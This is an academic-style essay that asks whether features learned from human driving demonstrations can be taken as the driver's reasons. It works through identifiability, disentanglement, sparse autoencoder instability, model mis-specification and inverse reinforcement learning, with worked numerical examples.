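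*Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the dispute, credits Davidson with overturning a consensus and making the causal view dominant. That view still has rivals, and *Reasons for Action* (2011) proposes an account that it calls minimal and formal. Both views require an end that the driver was pursuing, and a picture of an empty lane doesn't contain one. This is the main gap for a researcher interpreting features, whichever view they accept.

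### Does the feature stand for anything?

Psychologists have a similar problem with intelligence and extraversion, which they infer from test answers much as Hahn and Zoubir inferred features from scans. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) sets out the possible views. A realist holds that a variable such as intelligence exists whether or not anyone measures it. A constructivist holds that the human mind constructs it. An operationalist thinks it is only a summary of the scores, and an instrumentalist treats it as a tool for making predictions or condensing data.

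Borsboom and colleagues argue that only realism fits the way researchers use these models. A psychologist who estimates that John is more intelligent than Jane accepts that the estimate could be wrong, and it can only be wrong if there is a fact about which of them is more intelligent. The same applies to counting features. On artificial data, Hahn and Zoubir could measure the error in their estimate because they had put the features in themselves. Their count for the real traffic jam could only be wrong if the drive had a true number of features.

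But assuming that a variable exists doesn't show that it does. Borsboom and colleagues cite a demonstration in which people tossed coins and a researcher treated the results as answers to test questions. The Rasch model is a standard model in which a hidden ability determines how likely people are to answer correctly. It fit the results perfectly, although nobody thinks the coin-tossers differed in their ability to get heads.

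A good fit may not even show whether the underlying variable is continuous or categorical. A model with five continuous personality traits and a model with six distinct types of person can produce the same averages, variances and covariances. In driving, it could be similarly hard to tell whether a driver's concern about the gap rises gradually or the driver switches between a few habits.

Realism, the view that every feature corresponds to something real, also leaves open whether that thing is in the world or in the driver's mind. In Hahn and Zoubir's model, features combine to produce the scan, so the natural counterpart of a feature is something on the road, such as a car. Accepting realism therefore need not tell us anything about the driver's reasons.

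Borsboom and colleagues raise a further difficulty for variables that describe differences between people. They argue that the usual test models let us read "If Einstein had been less intelligent, he would have scored lower" only as a comparison between Einstein and someone else, not as a claim about a cause within Einstein. The same objection can be raised against hidden codes for driving style. A code might accurately separate drivers who tailgate from drivers who hang back without describing anything that happens when one of them brakes. The objection doesn't apply to Hahn and Zoubir's features, because they vary from moment to moment within one person's drive.

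Weinberger (2015) claimed that a latent variable can be a cause only if it acts within the person. In *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom (2015) credits Weinberger with spelling out how strong the assumptions behind latent variable models are.

### When a pattern may be enough

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) makes the strongest case that we don't need anything behind the pattern. It starts with a picture of 900 dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones along each row to form five black bars, spoiled by some random noise. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there is only a little noise, sending "ten black, ten white, and so on" with a list of exceptions takes fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description shorter than the dot-by-dot one. As the noise increases, the list of exceptions grows until the description saves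 nothing.

Dennett applies the same idea to beliefs and desires. If you throw a brick at someone, you can predict that he will duck by assuming that he sees it and doesn't want it to hit him. Trying to predict this by tracing the light into his eyes and the signals through his nerves would be hopeless. Dennett thinks beliefs are real because talking about them gives us so much predictive power. They needn't exist as separate items in the brain, and he cites Anscombe's "order which is there" in support. On this view, it would be a mistake to demand an inner fact beyond the pattern before accepting someone's reason.

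The driving features pass a relaxed version of this test that ignores the noise. The traffic jam has about 370 frames of 1,365 cells, or about 505,000 numbers. Each of the 31 pictures covers two successive grids, or 2,730 cells, so the pictures take about 85,000 numbers. Their coefficients add about 11,000, for a total of about 96,000. But most of what they compress is the appearance of the road. A much simpler way to compress the driver's actions is to list the moments when he switched from one action to another. That list describes a real pattern by Dennett's standard without giving any reasons for the actions.

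The test is therefore easy to pass. The philosopher James McAllister raises the general difficulty that data contain many patterns, and that we need some way to tell which are evidence of something in the world. Dennett's case for beliefs is convincing because beliefs help us predict many kinds of behaviour. If we know that the driver wants to get home, we can guess that he will take the faster road, skip the café and be annoyed by a closed bridge. The "empty lane" feature predicts only one kind of action, and Hahn and Zoubir tested it only on frames from the drive they had used for fitting.

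Dennett accepts an awkward consequence of his view, which is that when two conflicting interpretations of a person both predict well over the long run, there may be no deeper fact that makes one correct. He imagines Brown and Jones, who each have a reliable way of interpreting a woman called Ella. They usually agree, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones doesn't. Even if she does, Jones can treat it as one of the errors he expected, just as Brown does when he is wrong about what she orders for dinner. Similarly, "empty lane" and "out of the jam at last" might predict the driver's behaviour equally well, and Dennett would allow that there may be no answer to which was the driver's real reason.

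Dennett says that we can reject an interpretation if its defenders have to keep inventing far-fetched excuses for it. He also says that to find a predictive pattern of this kind is to find a causal power, which experimenters can test by varying the circumstances. For instance, a restaurant sign reading "Free Lunch" should attract more people in New York than in Tokyo, because more people in New York will understand it, and changing the typeface should have less effect.

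The test is more persuasive than the general claim, because the brake light on the dashboard is also a predictive pattern and doesn't make the driver brake. Dennett's argument therefore shows, at most, that we don't need to look for a separate item in the driver's brain, which is no reason to skip the experiment.

### Would the driver know?

Asking a driver why they acted may not reveal the reason. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. People sometimes don't notice what influenced them, how they responded, or the connection between the two. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that when people are asked for an explanation, they work out what would plausibly have caused such a response.

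If so, the driver's agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems. He might say that he accelerated because the lane was free, since that is why people usually accelerate. A researcher who looks at a picture of an empty lane would choose the same explanation for the same reason. Both would be applying common sense about driving, so the driver's answer wouldn't independently confirm the researcher's.

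In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) remark that *Telling More Than We Can Know* was perhaps the most cited article in recent research on consciousness, yet no experimental programme was continuing its work. They had developed a method for this, which they call choice blindness.

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports the first of these experiments. In it, 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face in each pair that they found more attractive. For six of the pairs, the experimenter then handed them a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of these six, he used a card trick to hand them the one they had rejected.

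Participants noticed the switch immediately in only 46 of 354 trials (13 per cent), or at most 26 per cent counting those who said later that they had noticed something. Even with unlimited time to choose between faces that looked quite different, they immediately noticed at most 27 per cent of the switches.

The others explained a choice they hadn't made. Three raters, who didn't know which explanations followed a switch, rated them no differently from the rest for emotion, detail or confidence. Some participants gave reasons that could only apply to the wrong face, like dark hair when they had picked the blonde woman. A few mentioned something true of their original choice, such as a smile, while holding a photograph of a woman who wasn't smiling.

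The experiment shows that a confident and detailed reason may be false, but not that people usually invent their reasons, which Johansson and colleagues call a radical reading of the results. The participants were in an unusual position because the experimenter had misled them about what they had chosen. A driver who has just braked for a child knows that he braked, and the child is a much more obvious reason than any difference between two strangers' faces.

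Critics complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report. A reanalysis of one of the Nisbett group's studies found evidence that participants had some access to what had influenced them. The critics suggested asking when people have such access, instead of whether they ever do.

Ericsson and Simon, psychologists who studied problem solving, defended reports in which people say what they are attending to while they perform a task, and trusted these more than later answers to questions about causes. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, takes their dispute with Nisbett and Wilson as typical of how polarised opinion on introspection had become.

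Davidson's position lies between these extremes. He thinks we usually know our own reasons without needing evidence, but can get them wrong, especially when we have two reasons and prefer one. A man who poisons Charles may want both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and he may be mistaken about which motive made him do it.

A running commentary would therefore be more useful than an interview after the drive. If the driver says "clear ahead" just before he accelerates, we have good evidence that he noticed the lane, which the reason claim requires, but weaker evidence that the lane made him accelerate. If he says nothing, we can't conclude that he didn't notice it, because experienced drivers respond to many things without remarking on them.

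### What each claim commits its holder to observing

| Claim about "empty lane" | What should be visible if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | The feature is high in new scans of empty lanes and low in others | It is also high when a lorry fills the lane |
| Predictive | On drives not used for fitting, predictions are better with the feature than without it | Predictions are no better than from his speed and last action |
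| Causal, about the driver | He accelerates more when someone empties the lane and leaves the rest of the scene alone | He carries on as before |
| Causal, about the trained model | Its predictions change when someone alters the feature | Its predictions stay the same |
| Reason | His actions follow what he believes about the lane and what he wants | He accelerates just as much when he hasn't noticed the lane or has nothing to gain |

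Evidence that a feature is the driver's reason for acting has to come from cases where the road differs from what he believes about it. If low sun makes an occupied lane look empty, a driver who acts because he thinks the lane is free should still accelerate. If he wrongly thinks a car is there, he should not. His aims should matter too. If he sped up to get home sooner, an empty lane should affect him less when he is in no hurry.

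## Do demonstrations determine which features are found, and how many?

Every claim about a feature such as "empty lane" assumes that the recordings single out that feature. If a different set of features fits the recordings equally well, a researcher's explanation of the driver's behaviour depends on which set the fitting procedure happened to return.

A feature is identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions determine it, up to harmless changes such as listing the features in another order. A whole model is identifiable if any two parameter settings that give the same probabilities to every possible recording differ only in such harmless ways. When a model isn't identifiable, recording more of the same behaviour doesn't show which setting is right, because the rival settings fit the new data equally well.

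### Two explanations of one recording

Suppose a laser scanner's grid has only two cells, one near the car and one further away, and the recording contains two situations. In situation (2, 1), the scanner measures a height of 2 in the near cell and 1 in the far cell, and the driver brakes. In situation (1, 2), the heights are swapped and the driver accelerates.

As in Hahn and Zoubir's driving model, each situation is a weighted sum of features, and the weights also determine the action probabilities. One possible pair of features is (2, 1) and (1, 2), which are the recorded scenes. Another is (3, 0) and (0, 3), which each fill a single cell. Two-thirds of (3, 0) plus one-third of (0, 3) gives (2, 1), so the single-cell features also reproduce the recording exactly. Suppose each feature has one action, which is braking if its near-cell value is larger and accelerating if its far-cell value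 is larger.

| | Whole-scene features (2, 1) and (1, 2) | Single-cell features (3, 0) and (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that rebuild (2, 1) | 1 and 0 | 2/3 and 1/3 |
| Weights that rebuild (1, 2) | 0 and 1 | 1/3 and 2/3 |
| Probability of braking in (2, 1) | 1 | 2/3 |
| Probability of accelerating in (1, 2) | 1 | 2/3 |

Under both pairs, the most probable action is the one the driver took, so both get a perfect score on a test that counts correct predictions. But the whole-scene features suggest that he recognised a kind of scene he brakes for, while the single-cell features suggest that he braked because a near obstacle outweighed a far one. Infinitely many other pairs also rebuild the scenes. For example, (2.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 2.5) do so with weights of 3/4 and 1/4.

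Both pairs of features rebuild the scans exactly, so only the actions can distinguish them, and only if one compares the probabilities of the actions and not just the most probable action. The action likelihood is the probability that a model assigns to all the actions the driver took. This is 1 × 1 = 1 for the whole-scene features and 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 for the single-cell features. Each further moment of the same behaviour multiplies the likelihood ratio in favour of the whole-scene features by 1.5, so after ten moments the ratio is about 58 to one.

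This depends on the driver being perfectly consistent. Suppose he brakes in (2, 1) only two times out of three, and accelerates in (1, 2) equally often. The single-cell features now predict his behaviour exactly. The whole-scene features can too if each is linked to a mixture of the two actions, so the two sets of features are tied again. Hahn and Zoubir expect each feature to point strongly to one action. For this less consistent driver, that expectation would favour the single-cell features, and therefore the explanation that he weighs near against far.

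The prior can also break the tie. In Hahn and Zoubir's model, two parts of the prior have opposite effects. One part, the preference for weights of zero, favours the whole-scene features, because each situation needs only one of them but two single-cell features. In the settings used for artificial data, a weight can take 100 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. A feature with one zero and one non-zero weight then has a prior probability of 1/6 × 1/99, while a feature with two non-zero weights has 1/3 × 1/99². This favours the whole-scene features by a factor of 49.5 for each feature, or about 2,450 for the pair.

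The other part of the prior is the Indian buffet process. Its formula favours the single-cell features by 2β² to one, where β controls how readily features share cells. At β = 1 this advantage is only two to one, and the preference for zero weights easily outweighs it. At β = 40 the advantage would be 3,200 to one, and the single-cell features would be selected instead, even though nothing about the driver has changed. An explanation selected by the prior therefore reflects what the researchers expect features to be like.

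### When are the parts unique?

Factor analysis, an older method, has the same problem. Psychologists use it to describe test scores as weighted sums of a few hidden factors, which they usually assume to be independent and normally distributed with equal spread. Plotting people by two such factors, say verbal and numerical ability, gives a round cloud of points. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new factors, overall ability and a leaning towards words or numbers. The cloud looks the same from the new axes, and adjusting the weights to match leaves every predicted score unchanged. Analysts often choose the rotation that makes the factors easiest to name, so a clear name is no evidence that they chose correctly.

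Hahn and Zoubir's model allows far fewer rotations because it is a non-negative factorisation, meaning that its features and weights can't be negative. In *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, Donoho and Stodden answer their title's question geometrically. They picture each observation as an arrow and the features as the edges of a cone, which must contain all the arrows and stay in the region where every coordinate is zero or more.

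In the two-cell example, the arrows (2, 1) and (1, 2) leave a gap on each side before the axes. A feature can point anywhere in the gap, which is why so many pairs work. Donoho and Stodden show more generally that data whose values are all strictly positive always leave room for many different cones. Repeating the same situations can't close the gaps, but observing the driver in new ones, such as (3, 0) and (0, 3), would. The whole-scene features couldn't rebuild (3, 0), because they would need weights of 2 and −1, and weights can't be negative in this model.

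Donoho and Stodden prove that the factorisation is unique, apart from the order and scale of the features, under three conditions. Every image must be a sum of non-negative parts, each part in each position must have a pixel that lights up for it alone, and the data must contain every combination of parts and positions. They tested this on 256 drawings of a swimmer with four limbs, each in one of four positions. A published algorithm recovered all 16 limb positions. However, the torso appears in every drawing, which violates the conditions, and the algorithm left traces of it in several of the limbs.

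Traffic meets these conditions poorly. Ten objects that can each be in one of two positions produce 1,024 combinations, nearly three times the number of frames in Hahn and Zoubir's traffic jam. Many combinations also never occur in real traffic, because drivers keep their distance. Something always in view, such as a crash barrier, could end up in any feature, as the swimmer's torso could. The conditions are sufficient, not necessary, so the driving features might still be unique, but we can't assume that they are.

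Even a change of scale matters in this driving model, though Donoho and Stodden rightly treat it as harmless for images. Replacing (3, 0) by (6, 0) halves its weight, and the model then gives braking and accelerating equal probability in (2, 1). The length of a picture is therefore part of the claim about what the driver does, and the recorded actions would count against choosing (6, 0).

### What happens in nonlinear models

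Most current models use neural networks, which can combine hidden factors in far more complicated ways than adding them. Until about 2018, many researchers hoped such networks would find the natural factors in data without labels for them. These researchers called a representation disentangled if each of its numbers changed with just one factor, such as the colour or position of an object.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unsupervised learning cannot recover the independent factors underlying data without assumptions about both the model and the data. They showed that for any set of independent factors, one can construct a scrambled set that is indistinguishable from the original, however much data is available.

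Suppose that drivers' caution and haste are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. We can convert each to the matching point on a standard normal distribution, so that a caution of 0.84 becomes 1 and a haste of 0.5 becomes 0. Across drivers, the converted pairs form a round cloud, which we can rotate by 45 degrees, as in factor analysis, before converting back. The new numbers for this driver are both 0.76. If haste rises to 0.84 while caution stays the same, they become 0.50 and 0.92. Both new numbers change although only haste did, yet across many drivers they are also independent and evenly spread. A network that reverses these steps before predicting behaviour will make exactly the same predictions as one that uses caution and haste directly.

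The theorem covers arbitrary models, so a method might still work on real data if its built-in assumptions suit that data. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of simple images with known factors. They tried six settings for each method and trained each setting with 50 random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's random starting point. They then scored how well each model had separated the factors.

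On average, the method explained 37 per cent of the variation in these scores. Method and setting together explained 59 per cent, and the random seed explained the remaining 41 per cent. A run with a bad setting and a lucky seed often beat one with a good setting and an unlucky seed. Researchers who don't know the true factors can't pick out the lucky runs, because measures such as how well a model rebuilt the images didn't reliably correlate with good separation. Choosing settings that had scored well on a different data set and measure matched or beat a random choice in only 54.9 per cent of trials.

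These were pictures of shapes, toy cars and similar objects, not demonstrations. But someone who fits a model to human behaviour is usually worse off, because they have no list of true factors to score the model against.

### Extra information that helps

Knowing when or where each recording took place can rule out the scrambling. Suppose that caution and haste are independent and normally distributed both in the morning and in the evening. In the morning each has a variance of 1, so every rotation of the pair fits the data equally well. In the evening, when people are going home, haste has a variance of 4 and caution still has 1. The 45-degree mixtures now have a correlation of 0.6, so they can't be the independent factors. Only the original pair, apart from changes in order, sign and scale, is independent at both times.

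Here the time of day is an auxiliary variable. The researchers observe it alongside the behaviour, and it changes the distribution of the hidden factors. Recordings from several environments, such as different cities, can serve the same purpose if the factors produce behaviour in the same way in all of them. The change must also affect the factors differently. If both variances rose to 4 in the evening, the cloud would still be round and the extra recordings would not help. Nonlinear models need more varied conditions than this two-factor example.

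Locatello and colleagues suggested several other kinds of help, including the order of events in time, information about which examples belong together, and interaction with the thing under study. Labels for some of the examples are the most direct kind. In *Interpretable Latent Spaces for Learning from Demonstration*, Hristov, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy (2018) tied each labelled concept to one hidden number. For instance, a separate classifier predicted colour from that number alone. Their work was about recognising objects during a demonstration, not choosing actions. They point out that different sets of labels can produce different representations of the same data, so the labels bring out distinctions that whoever chose them already had in mind.

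*Imitation Learning Based on Disentangled Representation Learning of Behavioral Characteristics* (Oishi, Sakaino and Tsuji, 2025) applied this idea to movement. A person operated a robot arm to wipe a whiteboard and labelled the wiping as weak, moderate or strong and as slow, moderate or fast. Training tied one hidden number to force and another to speed. The researchers then changed one number at a time and measured how far the robot's wiping was from what they had intended.

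In one version of the model, the labels reduced the error for speed to 0.22, compared with 1.06 to 1.11 for the three hidden numbers of the same model without labels. The labels worked less well for force. Its error was 0.63 whether the number meant for force or the one meant for speed was changed, so the labels didn't give force a number of its own. In another version, which used a different kind of network, the number assigned to force in the experimental setup followed speed instead, with an error of 0.43 for speed and 1.47 for force. The paper's discussion assigns the two numbers the other way round, but neither number controlled force under either assignment.

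The method failed when the robot had to pick up a block and put it down on the left, in the centre or on the right. The models with labels had errors between 0.97 and 2.06, but one model without labels had a hidden number that controlled the location almost perfectly, with an error of 0.05. Oishi and colleagues note that this didn't happen consistently in their other models, so it looks like one of the lucky runs that Locatello and colleagues described. All the models completed the task every time, so their success didn't show what each hidden number meant.

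### A recoverable code can be the wrong one

InfoGAIL, the imitation learner that separated overtaking on the left from overtaking on the right, had no such labels. It relies on mutual information, a measure of how much one learns about the hidden code by watching the behaviour. Li and colleagues can't calculate this directly, so they train a second network, Q, to guess the code, and use a quantity that can never exceed the mutual information:

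E[log Q(c | τ)] + H(c) ≤ I(c; τ)

Here c is the code, τ is a drive, and H(c) is the uncertainty about the code before anyone sees the drive. For a code with two equally likely values, H(c) is one bit. If Q always guesses the code correctly with certainty, the first term is zero and the quantity reaches its maximum of one bit.

The drives in this formula come from the trained policy, not from people. The computer draws a code at random, the policy drives with it, and Q predicts which code was used. The human recordings enter through another network, which is trained to distinguish the policy's driving from human driving and so pushes the policy's overall mixture of behaviour towards the human one.

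Suppose that people overtake in four equally common ways: left and fast, left and slow, right and fast, right and slow. A two-valued code could separate left from right, separate fast from slow, or group "left and fast" with "right and slow" and the other two together. In all three cases the policy can reproduce the human mixture and an observer can recover the code perfectly, so the objective scores them equally. If the drivers differed in preferred speed, a code for left and right would still get the maximum score but miss that difference.

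InfoGAIL might favour a sensible split in practice, partly because Q takes single moments as input instead of whole drives, which should favour differences that are visible most of the time. On overtaking, InfoGAIL sorted 81.9 per cent of the human moments correctly, compared with 55.4 per cent for k-means, a standard clustering method, and 90.8 per cent for a network trained with the correct labels. But Li and colleagues had chosen recordings with two main ways of overtaking and given the code two values. The result shows that the method can find a prominent split when the number of values is right, but not what it would find among drivers who differ in several ways.

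Sreeramdass, Paleja and colleagues (2025) show in *Generalized Behavior Learning from Diverse Demonstrations* how arbitrary the codes can become. An agent crosses a flat space from left to right, and the demonstrations differ only in how high or low they pass through the middle. They gave InfoGAIL a continuous code and a strong incentive to make it recoverable. Q, the network that infers the code, assigned many different codes to positions near the start, where the demonstrations hardly differ. Some of the policy's paths bunched together, and others strayed from the demonstrations with no clear pattern. Forcing nearby positions to have similar codes made the paths spread out smoothly, but many then missed the goal.

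Their alternative, Guided Strategy Discovery, tries to learn where the differences between demonstrations matter. The network that recognises human-like behaviour has one part shared by all codes and one specific to each. Training penalises the specific part, so the shared part has to cover as much as it can, including regions that only some demonstrators visited. The code can then change from one moment to the next only to the extent that the shared part rates the new situation and action as relevant to the task.

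Sreeramdass and colleagues tested the method in three simulations with programmed demonstrators. In each simulation, the demonstrators varied in a single known way: how fast a robot ran, where an arm placed an object, or how much distance a car kept when overtaking. The researchers held back parts of each range and checked whether the policy could produce the missing behaviour. The method's error was 18.3 per cent lower than the next best method's for values between those demonstrated, and 24.6 per cent lower for values outside that range.

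This is an improvement in producing new behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about the meaning of the code. Sreeramdass and colleagues sampled up to 50 codes at random and kept the one whose behaviour came closest to the target. A policy could do well on this test even if neighbouring codes produced unrelated behaviour, as long as some code produced the right one. In their only test with human demonstrations, an expert moved a robot arm through table-tennis strokes. They assumed that the height of the ball was one of the factors behind the different strokes, and measured how much the heights varied. The result doesn't show that the expert had been choosing a height.

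### Why the number of features can keep growing

A model can also describe the data well but get the number of underlying features wrong. The best evidence concerns mixture models, which assign each observation to one of several types, or components. A mixture model of braking might have one component for gentle stops and another for emergencies, each with a bell curve for how hard the driver brakes.

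Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, studied mixture models that assume a slightly wrong shape for their components. Such a model is mis-specified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the true process. They proved that, as the amount of data grows, the probability the model assigns to any particular number of components, including the correct one, goes to zero.

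The proof has two steps. First, with enough data, the model concentrates on descriptions that are extremely close to the true distribution. Second, a mixture with a fixed number of wrongly shaped components can get only so close. Three bell curves, for example, may fit a lopsided distribution fairly well, but some error remains however much data there is. As the data set grows, it therefore rules out three components, then four, and eventually any fixed number. The theorem assumes that adding components can bring the mixture as close to the true distribution as one likes, and that the components behave regularly, as ordinary bell curves do.

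Even a very small error in the assumed shape of the components can make the inferred number of components grow with the amount of data. Cai and colleagues generated data from two bell curves but took 1 per cent from a distribution of another shape, and the inferred number rose as they added data. When the true components were bell curves, the model settled on the correct number. In measurements of gene activity in 3,008 mouse brain cells, the model found the accepted number of cell types when they gave it 100 cells, and more and more types as they gave it the rest. Setting an upper limit doesn't solve the problem, because the count then tends to end up at the limit.

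If the same thing happened in the driving model, the 31 features in the traffic jam would partly reflect the length of the recording, and an hour of similar driving would yield more. That would make it harder to use the number of features to judge how many considerations a driver takes into account.

However, Cai and colleagues proved their theorem only for finite mixtures. They conjecture that it also holds for Dirichlet process mixtures, which allow infinitely many components. Their proof doesn't cover models based on the Indian buffet process, but there is good reason to suspect that a similar result holds for them. A car seen at gradually changing distances isn't really a sum of a few fixed pictures, so a model that represents it as one may add pictures as it gets more frames.

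The proof may also not carry over to the driving model, because it assumes that the model can approximate the true distribution as closely as one likes. A mixture with enough components can do this for almost any distribution. But the driving model's prior treats the presence of each feature as independent of the others, and the car ahead can't be at two distances at once. Adding more independent features may never capture that dependence, in which case the number of features might grow without limit or stop at a misleading value.

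### Different runs, different features

The same problem arises with sparse autoencoders, which find features in models that are already trained. Researchers choose the number of features in advance, but a second run may not find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) repeated the training on the same model and data, changing only the random seed. With about 131,000 features and one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, the runs shared only 30 per cent of their features.

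Paulo and Belrose saw the same effect in several layers of three language models and with two data sets. Autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of the strongest features at each moment were less stable than an older design that penalises the total strength of all features, even when both used equally few features at a time. The researchers conclude that the features are a useful way to break down a model's activity, but not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

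The figure of 30 per cent comes from language models, so it may not apply to robot policies. In the driving model, the features do determine the model's predictions, and the doubt is about whether the driver used them. If two sparse autoencoders describe a policy's activity differently, there is doubt about the trained policy as well as about the person who gave the demonstrations.

A defender of these features can reply that they don't all have to recur across runs. A researcher could interpret only those that do, and thirty per cent of 131,000 is still about 39,000 features. The others needn't be mistakes, because if the model contains more patterns than one autoencoder can represent, each run might find a different selection of real ones.

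The two-cell example supports a version of this reply. For every scene between the two recorded ones, the whole-scene features and the single-cell features both make braking more probable when the near cell is higher than the far cell. They differ only in how probable they make it. For the scene (1.8, 1.2), the probability is 80 per cent with the whole-scene features and 60 per cent with the single-cell features. "He tends to brake when the near object is taller" is therefore a safer description of his behaviour than any explanation based on a particular feature, because it doesn't depend on which of the two pairs of features the researcher happened to get.

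A feature that turns up consistently across runs isn't necessarily a reason for the behaviour, though. Repeated runs use the same recordings and share most of the same assumptions, so they can repeat the same mistake. For example, a feature for the brake light on the dashboard may well turn up in every run, even though the light comes on because the driver brakes.

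## Can a feature predict an action without being its cause?

A feature can predict an action well without having caused it, and more recordings of the same kind won't show that it isn't the cause. If researchers fit a mis-specified model to the demonstrator, they may attribute to a feature the effect of something the model leaves out, and so explain the demonstrator's behaviour wrongly. In causal confusion, by contrast, the trained policy learns the wrong cue and does act on it, so even a perfect description of the policy can be wrong about the demonstrator.

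### A straight line through a curve

In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Jacob Steinhardt notes that machine learning is good at predicting things that appear in the data, such as a driver's next action, but researchers often want to learn something that never appears there, such as the driver's goals. With enough data, and under some technical conditions, a correctly specified model will settle on the true values of its parameters. A mis-specified model has no true values, and the values that predict best may change with the circumstances, so they can't simply be declared correct.

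Steinhardt illustrates this with a straight line fitted to points on a curve. Stopping distance, for example, grows with the square of speed. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs v²/10 metres to stop, where v is its speed in metres per second. If we fit a line to speeds between 0 and 10 metres per second, each extra metre per second seems to add 1 metre. If we fit one to speeds between 20 and 30, it seems to add 5. The line from the slow speeds is within 1.7 metres of the correct distance at those speeds, but at 30 metres per second it predicts 28 metres when the car needs 90.

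A million measurements at slow speeds would give the same line, and a test on fresh measurements at slow speeds would seem to confirm it. This problem is therefore different from overfitting, which happens when there is too little data and noise drives the estimate.

### The man who buys cold drinks

The problem is harder to notice when the model contains a hidden variable with a meaningful name. Steinhardt considers a model that predicts which drink someone buys from inputs such as price and quantity. A hidden variable called utility, which represents how much the buyer values each drink, links the inputs to the purchase. The buyer likes cold drinks on warm days, but nobody recorded the temperature.

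Suppose a customer buys iced tea on 80 per cent of warm days and 20 per cent of cool ones, regardless of price. The shop discounts iced tea on 90 per cent of warm days and 10 per cent of cool ones. If warm and cool days are equally common, he buys it on 74 per cent of discount days and 26 per cent of other days. In a model that omits temperature, the discount will therefore look like a reason for his purchases. But if the shop then discounts iced tea all winter, when every day is cool, he will buy it on only 20 per cent of days.

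If the discounts had nothing to do with the weather, he would buy iced tea half the time at either price. The model might then show him as nearly indifferent between the drinks, although he has a fairly strong preference on any given day. Steinhardt expects a mixture of these errors in practice, and therefore systematic bias in what we infer about people's preferences.

Steinhardt calls it "a notational sleight of hand" to treat the hidden variable as the buyer's utility function because we gave it that name. The buyer does have preferences, and the model can be right or wrong about them. But the fitting procedure only requires the variable to help predict purchases, and the buyer's preferences may not have the form of a utility function. It is the same kind of mistake to credit an "empty lane" feature with the effect of a change in the speed limit.

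### Would predicting other situations settle it?

Steinhardt proposes a stricter standard, that a model should make good predictions across many counterfactual situations, meaning ones that could have arisen but didn't. The bargain explanation would fail if we used it to predict what happens when the shop discounts iced tea in winter. He thinks the standard requires a hidden variable to match reality only in the respects that would make a difference in some situation we could test. He also admits that it isn't clear how to train a model to meet the standard, since we usually have no data from counterfactual situations.

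One commenter on Steinhardt's essay doubted that counterfactuals get around mis-specification at all, because a wrong model can get the counterfactuals wrong too. That seems right, and it makes Steinhardt's standard a way of catching bad models rather than building good ones. The same commenter pointed out that a correlation can be very stable without being causal, as with the eye colours of siblings. Steinhardt would presumably answer that, for causal questions, the situations have to include the relevant intervention, as his essay requires.

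Another commenter objected that one of Steinhardt's examples, the correlation between margarine consumption and divorce, looks like a coincidence and so would be ordinary overfitting. This is fair, but it doesn't affect the drinks example, where the correlation is real and has a cause.

A third person suggested that the data are at fault rather than the model, because even a correct model can fail in new conditions if it has too little data. Richer data would help, since measurements at all speeds would show that a straight line doesn't fit stopping distances, but the model would still need a different curve. Someone else argued that a sufficiently capable learner would try other curves until one worked. That would probably succeed with stopping distances, but no curve relating only price to purchases can account for the effect of the weather.

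The last objection was that a correct model of a person might have to include every neuron in their brain. If so, every practical model of a demonstrator is mis-specified, and the important question is how much damage a small error does.

### The driver who doesn't notice the ice

Inverse reinforcement learning is especially prone to this problem because it has to assume something about how people turn their goals into actions. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse et al., 2025) simulates a driver who gets 100 points for reaching his destination and loses 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the drive. Two patches of ice carry no penalty themselves, but on them the car slips to one side or the other with probability 0.4. A driver who notices everything steers around both patches, while one with a strong tendency to ignore ice drives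 straight over them.

A standard method assumes that the driver notices everything and chooses well, so it has to explain his route over the ice by what he wants. Suppose a car is parked on one side of the ice. He has a 0.2 chance of sliding into it and losing 200 points, including the reward for arriving, which is an average loss of 40 points. Steering around the ice would lose him only a few points. The method can make his route look sensible by adding a bonus of nearly 40 points for driving on ice. The model then fits his behaviour, but an assistance system that used it might steer him towards ice as if he liked driving on it.

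Instead, Banerjee and colleagues infer what the driver ignores. In a test on 1,000 simulated drivers with known biases, their method recovered a tendency to ignore traffic cones more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars. In their model, people attend to whatever matters most for their plans, so even a driver inclined to overlook parked cars will usually notice them. But the method relies on being given the driver's goals to infer his biases.

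### When neither the goals nor the biases are known

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner stands for all the person's reasoning and biases, and it turns the reward function into a policy π, so p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann show that behaviour alone can't reveal both R and p, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

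A driver who brakes behind slower cars may want to avoid collisions and be good at it. He may instead want collisions but always choose the action least likely to cause one. Or he may want nothing and brake whenever a slower car is ahead. All three accounts predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, so even Steinhardt's standard can't distinguish them.

The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Putting a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner turns the driver who avoids collisions into the one who seeks them, so the two accounts are about equally simple. The account in which the driver wants nothing may well be simpler than either, because a realistic account has to specify how strong each of the driver's biases is and when it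 operates.

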